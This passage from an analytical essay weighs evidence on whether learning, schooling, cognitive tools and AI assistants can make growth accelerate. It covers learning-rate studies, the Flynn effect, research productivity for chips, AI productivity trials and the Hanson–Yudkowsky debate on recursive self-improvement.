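In 2023 Ken Koedinger of Carnegie Mellon University and three colleagues published a study that seems to contradict this. They analysed 1.3 million answers from nearly 7,000 students who were using educational software, from elementary school to college. Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, set out the model, which in simplified form is

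ln(p/(1 − p)) = θ + δT

Here p is the chance that a student gets an exercise right on the first try, and T is the number of earlier exercises on the same skill. The constant θ measures what the student knew at the start, and δ is the learning rate. With a typical δ of 0.09, each exercise raises the odds of a correct answer by about 9 percent. The typical student got 65 percent of answers right at first and needed about seven exercises to reach 80 percent.

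Students differed far more in where they started than in how fast they improved. *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues, 2026) found the same among 7,161 users of an app whose exercises a language model wrote. The table shows how many exercises students at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the ranking needed to reach 80 percent.

| Study and ranking | A quarter of the way up | Three quarters of the way up |
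|---|---|---|
| Koedinger, by starting knowledge | 13 | 4 |
| Koedinger, by learning rate | 8 | 7 |
| Beauchesne, by starting knowledge | 12.2 | 2.8 |
| Beauchesne, by learning rate | 8.3 | 7.0 |

Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024), in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, also found similar learning rates among more than 15,000 students of school mathematics. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* found that less prepared students in general chemistry started lower but improved at about the same rate as the others. Knowing more at the start seems to have given students a lead that stayed about the same size. If knowledge strongly accelerated learning, these large differences in starting knowledge should have produced large differences in learning rates.

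Lee and colleagues showed that the similarity depends partly on which answers go into the analysis. They fitted the same model to the same data but used only each student's first ten attempts at each skill. The spread in starting knowledge barely changed, while the spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118 percent. One likely reason is that learning curves flatten with practice, so a straight line through 100 attempts is much less steep than one through the first ten. In one college course, the 16 percent of practice sequences that ran past ten attempts supplied 80 percent of the data. Some tutoring programs also let students stop once they have mastered a skill, so fast learners contribute fewer answers.

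Even in the full data, learning rates vary considerably relative to the typical rate, though the differences are small in absolute terms. The median standard deviation of the learning rate was 0.025, and the typical rate was about 0.09, so a student one standard deviation above average gains about 1.8 times as much per exercise as a student one standard deviation below.

Justin Skycak, who has taught accelerated mathematics classes, objects in *Critique of Paper* that the model starts measuring learning too late. Students read or hear an explanation before the first exercise, and the model treats whatever they learn from it as prior knowledge. For example, a student who gets 75 percent right after the explanation might need three or four exercises to reach 80 percent, while one who starts at 55 percent might need 13. The formula gives them learning rates of about 0.08 and 0.09, so the student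 who needed far more practice counts as slightly faster. Skycak also describes a boy who earned the top score on an advanced calculus exam after about 400 problems, while a class of five who had each done about 4,000 averaged 3.6 out of 5. This is one teacher's account of an exceptional student, but similar rates in the middle of the range don't rule out very fast learners.

These objections are good reasons to doubt that everyone learns at nearly the same speed, but they aren't evidence that learning speeds up as people learn more. The model can't test that directly, because it gives each student one learning rate across all skills. A student who needed ten exercises for an early skill and five for a late one would be given a rate in between.

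### Better study methods

The software in these studies already provides much of what a good study method would. Beauchesne and colleagues list immediate feedback, hints on request, the chance to retry until the answer is right, and varied exercises. Simpson and colleagues suggest that this support may be one reason the students' learning rates were so similar. Someone who studies alone without feedback could probably learn much faster by adopting such methods.

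But a student can adopt each method only once. Simpson and colleagues cite research showing that people remember material longer if they take tests on it. A student who switches from rereading her notes to testing herself benefits from then on, but the switch doesn't make it easier to find another method as good. Better technology has not obviously reduced how much practice students need either. Students using the AI-written exercises took about seven to reach 80 percent, roughly the same as students using expert-written ones. The app made exercises much cheaper to produce, but students did not learn more from each one.

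### What a year of school does to IQ

School is a much larger intervention than brain training, and it does raise scores on intelligence tests, which have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 142 estimates covering more than 600,000 people. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease* reports their finding that each extra year of education raises IQ by about 1 to 5 points.

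As with wages, researchers use natural experiments to separate the effect of schooling from the advantage abler students already have. One method compares children born just before and just after the birthday cut-off for starting school, who are almost the same age but differ by a year of schooling. Another uses reforms such as Norway's, which raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine at different times in different areas between 1955 and 1972. According to *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, men's scores at military enlistment imply a gain of 3.7 points for each added year.

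To study higher education, researchers have mostly had to compare people who had the same test score earlier in life but then got different amounts of schooling. This evidence is weaker because no test measures ability perfectly. Among people with the same early score, those who go on to university were probably somewhat more able than the score suggested, and would have done better later anyway. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability* finds a smaller effect of higher education after allowing for this error.

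In Ritchie and Tucker-Drob's results, starting school a year earlier adds 5.2 points, an extra year of basic education adds 2.1, and a year of higher education adds 1.2. This looks like the decline Hanson expected, but each figure comes from a different method, so the true decline could be larger or smaller. There is no sign that later years add more, which we would expect if each year of school made the next more effective.

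School would have to raise general ability to speed up learning across all subjects. Psychologists infer this ability from the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* tested whether education raises it, using 1,091 people who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and ten different tests at about 70. The data best fit a model in which education improved particular skills directly instead of raising general ability. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* notes that schools mainly aim to teach specific knowledge and skills, though these may also help people reason, for instance by giving them better strategies. A specific skill such as reading can still help with nearly every later subject, but learning to read is a one-time gain.

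### The Flynn effect

Gains that feed back through teaching might be too slow to see within one lifetime but visible across generations. Hanson gave the Flynn effect as an example, the long rise in average IQ scores, which he described as steady.

*The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites two meta-analyses that put the rise in IQ scores at about 3 points per decade over the past century. According to Scientific American's *Can We Keep Getting Smarter?*, extending the trend backwards would give the average Briton of 1900 an IQ of around 70 by the standards of 1990. James Flynn, after whom the effect is named, thought that modern life had taught people to take abstract and hypothetical questions seriously, and didn't believe that people in 1900 had been that much less intelligent. He described interviews in which peasants were told that bears are always white where there is snow,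 and that there is always snow at the North Pole. When asked what colour the bears there were, they answered that they had only ever seen brown bears.

*Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* describes an uneven rise, with periods of rapid gains separated by periods of little or no improvement, followed by a general slowdown late in the century. In some countries, scores then fell. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* reviews conscripts' test results, which are useful because they cover a large share of young men. Norwegian scores rose until the mid-1990s, when arithmetic and vocabulary scores began to decline sharply. Finnish scores rose from 1988 to 1997 and then fell. Danish scores rose from the 1950s to the 1980s, especially among lower scorers, and fell in the early 2000s.

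Researchers have proposed many causes for the rise, including better nutrition and health care, smaller families, less exposure to lead, and greater familiarity with tests. More schooling is one of the better-supported explanations. If each year of school adds 2 points, a country that lengthens the average education by a year per decade would gain 2 of the usual 3 points from that alone. Most of these causes eventually run out, because there is less left to gain once children are well fed and nearly everyone finishes school.

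That could explain a plateau, but not a fall. Two researchers attributed the Finnish decline to less able people having more children. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* reports the opposite pattern in Sweden, where men born between 1951 and 1967 had more children if they had scored higher. For Norway, the Nordic review cites work that points to outdated vocabulary questions and the use of digital tools for arithmetic. It also cites a recent study of the Norwegian armed forces that attributes changes in scores partly to the tests themselves. In Austria, average scores rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between different tests weakened. People may be becoming more specialized, in which case a change in the average score is weak evidence of a change in general ability.

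In the United States, IQ scores rose about 3 points per decade for about a century, but *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* questions whether these gains still appear in the newest edition of a leading IQ test for adults.

Hanson was therefore wrong that the rise was steady, but the actual record gives even less support to the idea that the rise feeds on itself. The record is still a weak test of what would happen with strong feedback. In an email exchange that Hanson quoted in December 1998, Yudkowsky objected that all of Hanson's examples involved roughly constant intelligence and no positive feedback. He was right about causes such as nutrition and lead, because higher IQ scores don't directly reduce people's exposure to lead. Most research also compares the scores of different generations at a given age. *It Runs in the Family* notes that few studies have asked whether later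 generations develop faster, which would be closer to learning to learn.

### A loop that fades

Schooling and intelligence reinforce each other, because more intelligent people stay in education longer and education raises their scores. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease* estimated both effects using genetic differences between people as a natural experiment. An extra 3.6 years of schooling (one standard deviation) raised intelligence by 0.57 standard deviations, and the effect of intelligence on schooling was similar in size.

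Suppose both effects are exactly 0.57. Someone who gets an extra 3.6 years of education gains 0.57 standard deviations of intelligence, which leads to another 0.57 × 0.57, or 0.32, standard deviations of education, about 1.2 years. The next round adds about 0.4 years, and the total levels off at about 5.3 years, roughly half more than the original gain. For the total to keep growing without levelling off, each round would have to be at least as large as the last, so the product of the two effects would have to be 1 or more. The estimates may also include some of the feedback already, in which case the loop is even weaker.

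None of the three routes has yet produced a learning rate that keeps rising. The evidence is strongest against general ability as a route, since training barely raises it and the gains from school appear to be mostly in particular skills. Better methods speed up learning, but Harlow's monkeys had almost nothing left to gain after a few hundred problems. The role of prior knowledge is the least settled, because researchers have mostly compared different students instead of following the same student from one skill to the next. Tutoring software already records students' answers, which researchers could use to check whether a student's twentieth skill takes fewer exercises than her first, after allowing for how hard each skill is.

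## How much cognitive tools raise output

People who can't learn any faster can still get more done with better tools. In 1998 Hanson argued that engineers' better computers had not accelerated Moore's law, but he had no figures on how much research went into it.

### More researchers for the same progress

Two decades later, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, provided the figures. They found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They define

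research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is spending on research divided by the average income of men with a university degree. This converts everything a company spends on research, including equipment, into the number of graduates it could have hired with the money. Without this conversion, research would seem to become less productive simply because salaries rise as the economy grows.

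An earlier version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), adds up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. Between 1971 and 2014 the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold, while chip density kept doubling about every two years, or 35 percent a year with continuous compounding. Research productivity therefore fell to an eighteenth of its original level, a decline of 6.8 percent a year. Counting only the research that the companies' patents link to semiconductors gives an 8-fold rise in research effort, and a broader count gives a 26-fold rise.

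The number of researchers rose 18-fold over 21 or 22 doublings of chip density, so each doubling needed about 14 percent more researchers than the one before. If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level and each doubling had instead taken 14 percent longer than the one before, chips in 2014 would have been roughly a thousand times as dense as in 1971, rather than three million times.

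As with chips, research productivity fell for crop yields, for the treatment of cancer and heart disease, and in more than 85 percent of the companies that Bloom and colleagues sampled. Across the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed somewhat.

These figures describe researchers together with their tools. An engineer in 2014 had far better computers than one in 1971 and still contributed less to the growth rate. If the tools made no difference, the problems became 18 times as hard, and if they made each engineer five times as productive, the problems became 90 times as hard. The data fit either case, so they support Hanson's claim that the work got harder but don't show how much the tools helped.

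### Objections to the measure

The result depends on measuring progress in percentages. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, point out that if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors instead of a fixed percentage, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold over the same period. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly objects that going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density is a far bigger step than the first doubling, so it is unsurprising that it takes about 25 times as many researchers. Bloom and colleagues replied to Guzey's group that ideas have no natural unit, and that their own claim is about how hard it is to sustain exponential growth.

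Both descriptions are correct, and the research equation used earlier, dA/dt = kSA^φ, shows how they fit together. Each researcher in 2014 added far more transistors than one in 1971, so earlier progress helped and φ is above 0. But each added a smaller percentage, so φ is below 1. If A stands for chip density, the 18-fold fall in research productivity and the three-million-fold rise in density give

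φ = 1 − ln 18 / ln 3,000,000 ≈ 0.81

The 8-fold and 26-fold estimates give φ values of 0.86 and 0.78. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate keeps rising only if φ is above 1, so percentages are the right measure here. Chip research was much closer to that threshold than a typical factory, but still below it. Since the researchers used computers throughout, this exponent already includes any help better chips gave in designing the next ones.

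Guzey and colleagues also question the 18-fold figure itself. They start with the 8-fold estimate and halve it, on the assumption that semiconductor research now covers many more products than processors. They then divide by four in case the most talented engineers moved to software, which leaves no increase in effort. They don't believe this conclusion and offer it only to show how sensitive the figure is to such assumptions.

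Bloom and colleagues' method makes some allowance for talent, because less able researchers usually earn less. Guzey and colleagues reply that pay hardly reflects ability. Steve Wozniak, the engineer who designed Apple's first computers, earned about 1.2 times the average graduate's income at Hewlett-Packard in 1976. This is a fair point about exceptional people, but the adjustments are guesses that all push in the same direction, so they cast more doubt on the exact size of the increase than on whether it was large.

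In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) used 45 years of American companies' patents to study the discovery of ideas separately from their effect on growth. They found that patents per unit of research input have increased, but the average company's growth has declined once they account for growth in its patents. If they are right, ideas are as easy to find as ever and something else is holding back growth, so a tool that helped researchers produce more ideas might do little for the economy.

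### Chip design without the tools

Nobody seems to have estimated how much slower Moore's law would have been without computer aids. The closest figures are for the cost of designing a chip, from the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), the chip industry's shared planning document. For the roadmap, the research firm Gartner/Dataquest measured how many logic gates (circuits that perform one basic logical operation) a designer could complete in a year. The table gives some of the figures from ITRS's *Design* (2011).

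| Year | New method | Gates per designer per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Starting point | 4,000 |
| 1993 | Automatic layout by the design team | 5,550 |
| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks | 40,000 |
| 2001 | Integrated design software | 91,000 |
| 2005 | Modelling above the level of circuits | 200,000 |
| 2007 | Reuse of very large blocks | 600,000 |
| 2009 | Many identical processor cores | 1,200,000 |

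Designers became 300 times as productive, an increase of about 31 percent a year. A typical chip for a portable device had 48.9 million gates in 2011. Designing it would have taken one designer about 12,000 years at the 1990 rate and 41 years at the new one. The roadmap estimates that the hardware design cost $25.7 million and would have cost about $7.7 billion without the methods introduced since 1993.

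No company would have spent $7.7 billion on designing such a chip. For $25.7 million, designers using 1990 methods could have completed about 163,000 gates, which would put them about 16 years behind if complexity doubles every two years. Manufacturers might still have shrunk transistors, but they would have had less reason to pay for it if nobody could design chips that used the smaller ones.

Most of the 300-fold gain came from reusing finished blocks and repeating identical cores, rather than from engineers designing circuits faster. This copying accounts for a factor of about 37, because a designer gets credit for every gate in a copied block. Better software and a different division of labour account for the remaining factor of about 8.

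The figures are rough. The trade website Design & Reuse reported complaints that the roadmap's chart of design costs used data from only one company and one design. The roadmap cites a Japanese estimate for 1999 that is 6 to 12 times as high as Gartner's. The full table also lists the same 38.9 percent gain for two unrelated improvements and the same 63.6 percent gain for two others, so these numbers look more like expert judgement than measurement.

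But even a much smaller gain would fit Hanson's description of engineers who got smarter while their tasks got harder. ITRS's *Design* (2001) estimated that designing a chip for a handheld organizer cost about $15 million. Ten years later each designer was 13 times as productive, yet designing a chip for a portable device cost 70 percent more. Both editions warn that the number of transistors on a chip was growing faster than engineers' ability to use them.

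The tools also shifted the difficulty to checking designs and writing software. By 2001, microprocessor teams had twice as many engineers checking designs as making them, and software made up 80 percent of the cost of developing devices with built-in computers. Customers may also have gained less than the number of transistors suggests. Both editions mention a rule of thumb in consumer electronics that a product's usefulness grows linearly while its transistor count grows exponentially. Vinge's invented law about software and hardware had the same form.

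### AI assistants at work

Assistants built on language models are the newest of these tools, and researchers have tested them with control groups. In one of the best-known studies, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents while their company gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies, which agents could edit or ignore. *Experimenting with Generative AI* (2024) cites the study's first version, which found that productivity, measured mainly by the number of problems an agent solved per hour, rose 14 percent.

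The largest effect comes from a laboratory task in which Sida Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a simple web server. Those who used GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types, took 55.8 percent less time. Effects in ordinary work were smaller. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarizes three field experiments by Cui and colleagues with 4,867 developers, in which those with an assistant completed 26 percent more tasks. It also reports that access to Copilot raised the number of code changes developers submitted each week by 13 to 22 percent at Microsoft but by only about 8 percent at Accenture, two of the companies in the experiments.

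AI can also make work worse. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that consultants who used GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities were less likely to find a correct solution than those without it.

In 2025 the AI evaluation group METR found that AI slowed down experienced programmers. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes how 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had known for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When allowed AI, most developers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

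Developers took 19 percent longer on tasks with AI (margin of error 2 to 39 percent). *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) points out that they thought AI had made them faster. This is a good reason to distrust surveys, the most common way of measuring the productivity of AI-assisted programmers.

METR started a larger experiment in August 2025 with newer AI tools, including agents that carry out programming tasks on their own. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the time per task by 18 percent for the ten developers who had taken part before, and by 4 percent for the new participants. Neither result rules out a small slowdown.

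METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of the participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse. Developers who ran several agents at once couldn't say how long each task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

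The table puts the results in order of the tools' age.

| Study | AI tool | Work | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Early GPT model | Customer support | 14% more output |
| Peng and colleagues | Early Copilot | One set programming task | 56% less time |
| Cui and colleagues | Early Copilot | Programming at three companies | 26% more tasks completed |
| METR, 2025 | Tools of February to June 2025 | Experienced developers' own projects | 19% more time |
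| METR, 2026 (returning developers) | Tools since August 2025 | Own projects | 18% less time, uncertain |
| METR, 2026 (new developers) | Tools since August 2025 | Own projects | 4% less time, uncertain |

None of these trials covers the models of late 2026, and the first four used models now long out of date. The way people use the tools has also changed. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of a rollout at Microsoft, notes that earlier research on developers' real output mostly covered assistants inside code editors rather than command-line agents.

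The average for a set of tasks can also hide large differences. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the newer data and found a speedup of 6 percent overall. The speedup was 12 percent on tasks where the developers had expected AI to save a lot of time, and 25 percent for the developer who seemed to benefit most. The 25 percent figure is likely to be too high because it is the largest of 57 rough estimates, and chance will push some of them up.

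A large gain on particular tasks may have a small effect on a whole job. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites a 2024 study of eleven occupations in Denmark, where users of AI chatbots reported saving an average of 2.8 percent of their working hours. An assistant that shortens some tasks by a fifth would save about that much if those tasks made up a seventh of the working week. The figure is based on users' own estimates and 2024 models, so it is weak evidence of how much time agents can save now.

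Researchers don't agree on what to measure. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed the research on coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, though a single study typically uses about five. They conclude that the assistants can help, but the effect depends on the setting. More code changes per week, for example, would not be a gain if colleagues had to spend the saved time fixing them.

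### Novices, experts and practice with the tool

In most early trials, beginners gained more than experts. The customer-support assistant helped novice and less skilled agents most. In the experiments by Cui and colleagues, junior developers got most of the benefit, while senior developers who knew their code well showed little or no speedup.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that an AI assistant shortened chats and raised customers' ratings overall, but also found signs that it can disrupt the work of the best agents. Customers came back with the same problem as often as before, so the agents may have become faster and more pleasant without solving more problems for good.

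Novices probably gain more because the assistant passes on the methods of the best workers. This kind of gain has a ceiling. Suppose half the agents in a call centre solve two problems an hour and the other half solve three. If an assistant brings the slower half up to three, average output rises by 20 percent and then stops. Further gains have to come from better methods, which in the past came from the top agents. If the assistant doesn't help those agents, or hinders them, it won't speed up the discovery of better methods.

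Beginners may not gain the most from newer tools. The developers in METR's second experiment had a median of ten years' experience, and METR thinks AI probably sped them up. An agent that writes a whole program can do more than pass on what the user's best colleague would have done. Someone who can judge the result may therefore gain more than a beginner, but these trials didn't test that.

Users may also get better at using the tools with practice. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* mentions a study in which the gains from Copilot grew over time. In METR's second experiment, the returning developers gained more than the newcomers, which would fit if experience with AI helps. But the newcomers worked on different and often smaller projects, and the margins of error overlap widely. The tools also kept improving during these studies, so to find out how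 much of the gain comes from practice, researchers would have to keep the same version of a tool in use for a long time.

### What remains without the tool

An assistant might teach its users something, or it might do the part of the work they would have learned from. In the customer-support study, agents apparently learned from the assistant's suggestions. *When the Scaffold Stays On* reports that when the assistant was down, agents who had used it still handled chats faster than before they had it.

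*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, describes an experiment with nearly a thousand students in a Turkish high school. During mathematics practice, some students could use a version of GPT-4 that worked like an ordinary chatbot. Others used a tutor version, which had instructions from teachers to give hints instead of answers. A control group had only books and notes. The chatbot raised scores on the practice problems by 48 percent, and the tutor by 127 percent.

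The students then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than the control group. Those who had used the tutor did about as well as the control group despite their much better practice scores, so the tutor had not measurably improved their skill.

In a 2025 experiment at Harvard by Gregory Kestin and colleagues, 194 physics students learned one topic from an AI tutor at home and another in a class built around active exercises. They learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in less time. The tests came soon after two short lessons, so we don't know how much the students remembered later. The gains would compound only if each lesson made the next one faster.

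Experts can lose existing skills as well as fail to gain new ones. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found such growths in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres adopted it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The researchers compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. The doctors were very experienced, so inexperience is unlikely to explain it.

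These results suggest that a tool's effect on skill depends on what the user still has to do. A support agent reads each suggestion, decides whether to send it and sees how the customer reacts, whereas a student who copies a solution skips the reasoning that the exam will test.

### Telling level effects from a growth effect

Most of these trials compare output with and without a tool at one point in time, so they can show whether the tool raises output, but not whether it also makes people improve faster.

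The table compares the output of three hypothetical workers with that of people who have no tools. Ann gets a tool that makes her 20 percent more productive, and she keeps using it. Ben gets a new tool every year, and each adds 10 percent. Cara's tool gives her no immediate advantage, but it helps her learn, so her output grows 4 percent a year faster than that of people without it.

| Years of use | Ann | Ben | Cara |
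|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 1.61 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 2.59 | 1.48 |
| 20 | 1.20 | 6.73 | 2.19 |
| 20, with no new tools after year 5 | 1.20 | 1.61 | 2.19 |

A one-year trial would make Cara's tool look the least useful. Ben's output grows fastest, but he isn't learning any faster than anyone else, and his growth stops as soon as he stops getting new tools. To distinguish Ben's case from Cara's, researchers would have to stop updating the tool and check whether the gap between users and non-users keeps widening.

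None of the AI trials has tested over several years whether gains compound. METR's design couldn't detect compounding even in a longer study, because the same developers did tasks both with and without AI. Anything they learned from the AI would also have made them faster without it, shrinking the measured difference. Researchers would need to assign each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole study, but METR found that many developers now refuse to give up AI for even half of their work.

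The existing evidence mostly resembles Ann's or Ben's case. METR's estimate for experienced developers went from a slowdown to a probable speedup within about a year. If that change is real, better tools are a more likely cause than faster learning, since people don't usually improve that much at work they have done for a decade. The support agents who stayed faster during outages had gained some skill of their own. That is a lasting benefit, but it would count as a growth effect only if their lead also kept growing.

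Chip designers are the clearest case of Ben's kind of growth, and their record is long enough to check for acceleration. The roadmap lists a new method about every two years. By its figures, designers' productivity grew by about 33 percent a year between 1990 and 2001 and by about 29 percent a year between 2001 and 2011. The growth rate fell slightly, when it should have risen if better chips had sped up the design of their successors enough to cause runaway growth.

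Growth like Ben's would speed up only if the tools arrived faster or added more. That depends on the people and machines that make the tools, not on the users. For chips, the doublings kept coming every two years because companies put about 14 percent more research into each one than into the one before.

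## Whether people and machines together could produce runaway growth

Tools keep raising output only if someone keeps making better ones. If the people who make the tools also use them, each improvement can speed up the next. The American engineer Douglas Engelbart planned such a loop in his 1962 paper "Augmenting Human Intellect". His team would build computer tools for its own work, use them to build better tools, and repeat. Engelbart called this bootstrapping.

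### Why Engelbart's loop did not run away

In 1968 Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco his team's mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext, the system of linked pages that the web later used. These tools were decades ahead of their time, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) opens with posts from November 2008, in which Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that asks investors to fund a set of tools that improve one another. Such a set can improve quickly when the circle of tools is short and each tool greatly improves the next. Hanson thought these bursts usually run out soon, and that no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

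Engelbart came closer to running UberTool than anyone else Hanson knew. He understood early that computers were especially suited to improving one another, and he knew in detail what the tools would look like. Yet his team doesn't seem to have become radically more productive, even at improving its tools. Hanson thought this was because a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. He doubted that seeing a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much.

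One team's failure is weak evidence, especially since the team ran out of money. But the computer industry later adopted most of Engelbart's ideas and had the large community he lacked, and its chip designers' productivity still didn't accelerate.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak because it had low "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought this largely explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. Hanson answered that he wasn't sure he understood the idea and didn't see why AIs would build on earlier successes more than human teams with tools do.

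Later in the debate, Yudkowsky applied the idea to diminishing returns. Schooling, practice and tools change what a brain knows and what it has to work with, but they don't change the basic design that natural selection gave it. A mouse helped Engelbart's programmers edit text faster, but they still thought with the same kind of brain. An AI that can rewrite its own program can improve the part that does the thinking, and the improved version then looks for the next improvement. Yudkowsky had already made a similar objection in 1998 to Hanson's examples.

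This is a good reason not to treat the human record as decisive, but it doesn't show how much a machine would gain by rewriting itself, since the machine's design may also run out of easy improvements. Yudkowsky argued that steady growth would require diminishing returns to balance the feedback almost exactly, so the machine would probably either stall or take off. The feedback equation, dA/dt = kA^r, only partly supports his argument. Exponential growth does require r to be exactly 1, but at r = 0.9 ability grows as the tenth power of time, which is neither a stall nor an explosion.

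Hanson's point about small insights also applies to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes most AI progress as incremental: researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. But if machines can find and fix these small problems themselves, a company no longer needs a large human community to do it.

### Chalmers and Thorstad

The philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's argument in 2010 as a series of steps. People will build a machine as intelligent as they are. They or the machine will then extend the same methods to build one more intelligent than any human. Such machines will design still better ones, until one exceeds the most intelligent human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse. The last step depends on Chalmers's "proportionality thesis" that more intelligent designers can build proportionately more intelligent machines.

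Suppose each machine designs a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself. After 48 rounds, the latest machine is about 100 times as intelligent as the first. That takes 48 years if a round takes a year, and 11 months if a round takes a week. Growth is exponential in both cases. If Chalmers's argument works, it shows that machines can go far beyond people, but growth becomes runaway only if the rounds get shorter or the gains get larger.

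How we measure intelligence also matters. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen in roughly a straight line. Each constant rise in rating multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by a constant factor, so the same progress is linear in rating and exponential in odds. A "proportionate" gain in intelligence therefore has no definite size until someone chooses a scale.

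In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad grants that machines may reach human intelligence but disputes the assumptions about growth after that. His first objection is that these assumptions are extraordinary and need strong evidence. An intelligence that grows by 2 percent a year takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. In a hyperbolic model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the same growth takes 17.9 months, and intelligence becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad adds that even real periods of fast growth often end early, as happened with world population.

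His second objection is that good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. He also cites the 18-fold rise in the research needed to keep Moore's law going. His other objections are that one slow step can hold up a whole process, that physical resources are limited, and that enormous gains in hardware have not produced equally large gains in intelligence.

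The first objection is fair, and none of Chalmers's steps supplies the evidence Thorstad asks for. The second is weaker than it looks, because the chip data can support the opposite conclusion. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort. The researchers were people, so better chips did not increase their number. If they had been programs running on the chips, the same density gains could have multiplied their speed or number by something like three million, while achieving those gains took only 18 times the research effort. In the research equation, this would raise the feedback exponent from about 0.81 to 1.81, well above the threshold of 1.

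This calculation shows that diminishing returns which keep human research from accelerating may be too weak to hold back research by machines. If they are, runaway growth depends on how much of the work the machines can do. The calculation doesn't show that chips would have improved explosively, because no machine could do the research at the time and new chip factories take years to build.

### When people must do a tenth of the work

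Suppose 100 researchers each spend 10 percent of their time deciding what to try next, and machines take over the rest of their work and do it instantly. The researchers can then spend all their time on decisions, so the team gets ten times as much done. Making the machines better at their part adds nothing more, because the team's pace now depends only on how fast the researchers make decisions.

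Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If people's part takes a share h of the original time, and machines do the rest m times as fast as before, then

speedup = 1/(h + (1 − h)/m)

The table gives the speedup of the whole process for three values of h.

| Speed of the machines' part | People do 50% | People do 10% | People do 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
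| 100 times | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 |
| Infinite | 2 | 10 | 100 |

Research at Anthropic has already run into this limit. As its AI model Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review of that code became a bottleneck.

If people must do a fixed share of the work, the pace of research makes a one-time jump (a level effect), though the technology it produces may then grow much faster. If Hanson's engineer has to do a tenth of each month-long step herself, at a fixed speed, a step can never take less than about three days. If difficulty rises just fast enough that each step would otherwise still take a month, her growth goes from 1 percent a month to 1 percent every three days and stays there. If difficulty rises faster, her growth slows again after the jump. The machines cannot keep raising her growth rate in either case.

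The limit keeps rising only if the human share keeps shrinking. Cutting that share from 10 percent to 5 raises the limit from 10 to 20, and cutting it to 2.5 percent raises it to 40. If each halving made the next one come sooner, research could accelerate for as long as this continued. But by the time the limit reached 1,000, people would be doing a thousandth of the original work. Intelligence augmentation keeps people in the work, so when Amdahl's law applies, it can produce runaway growth only by turning into automation.

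### When machines can partly replace the human step

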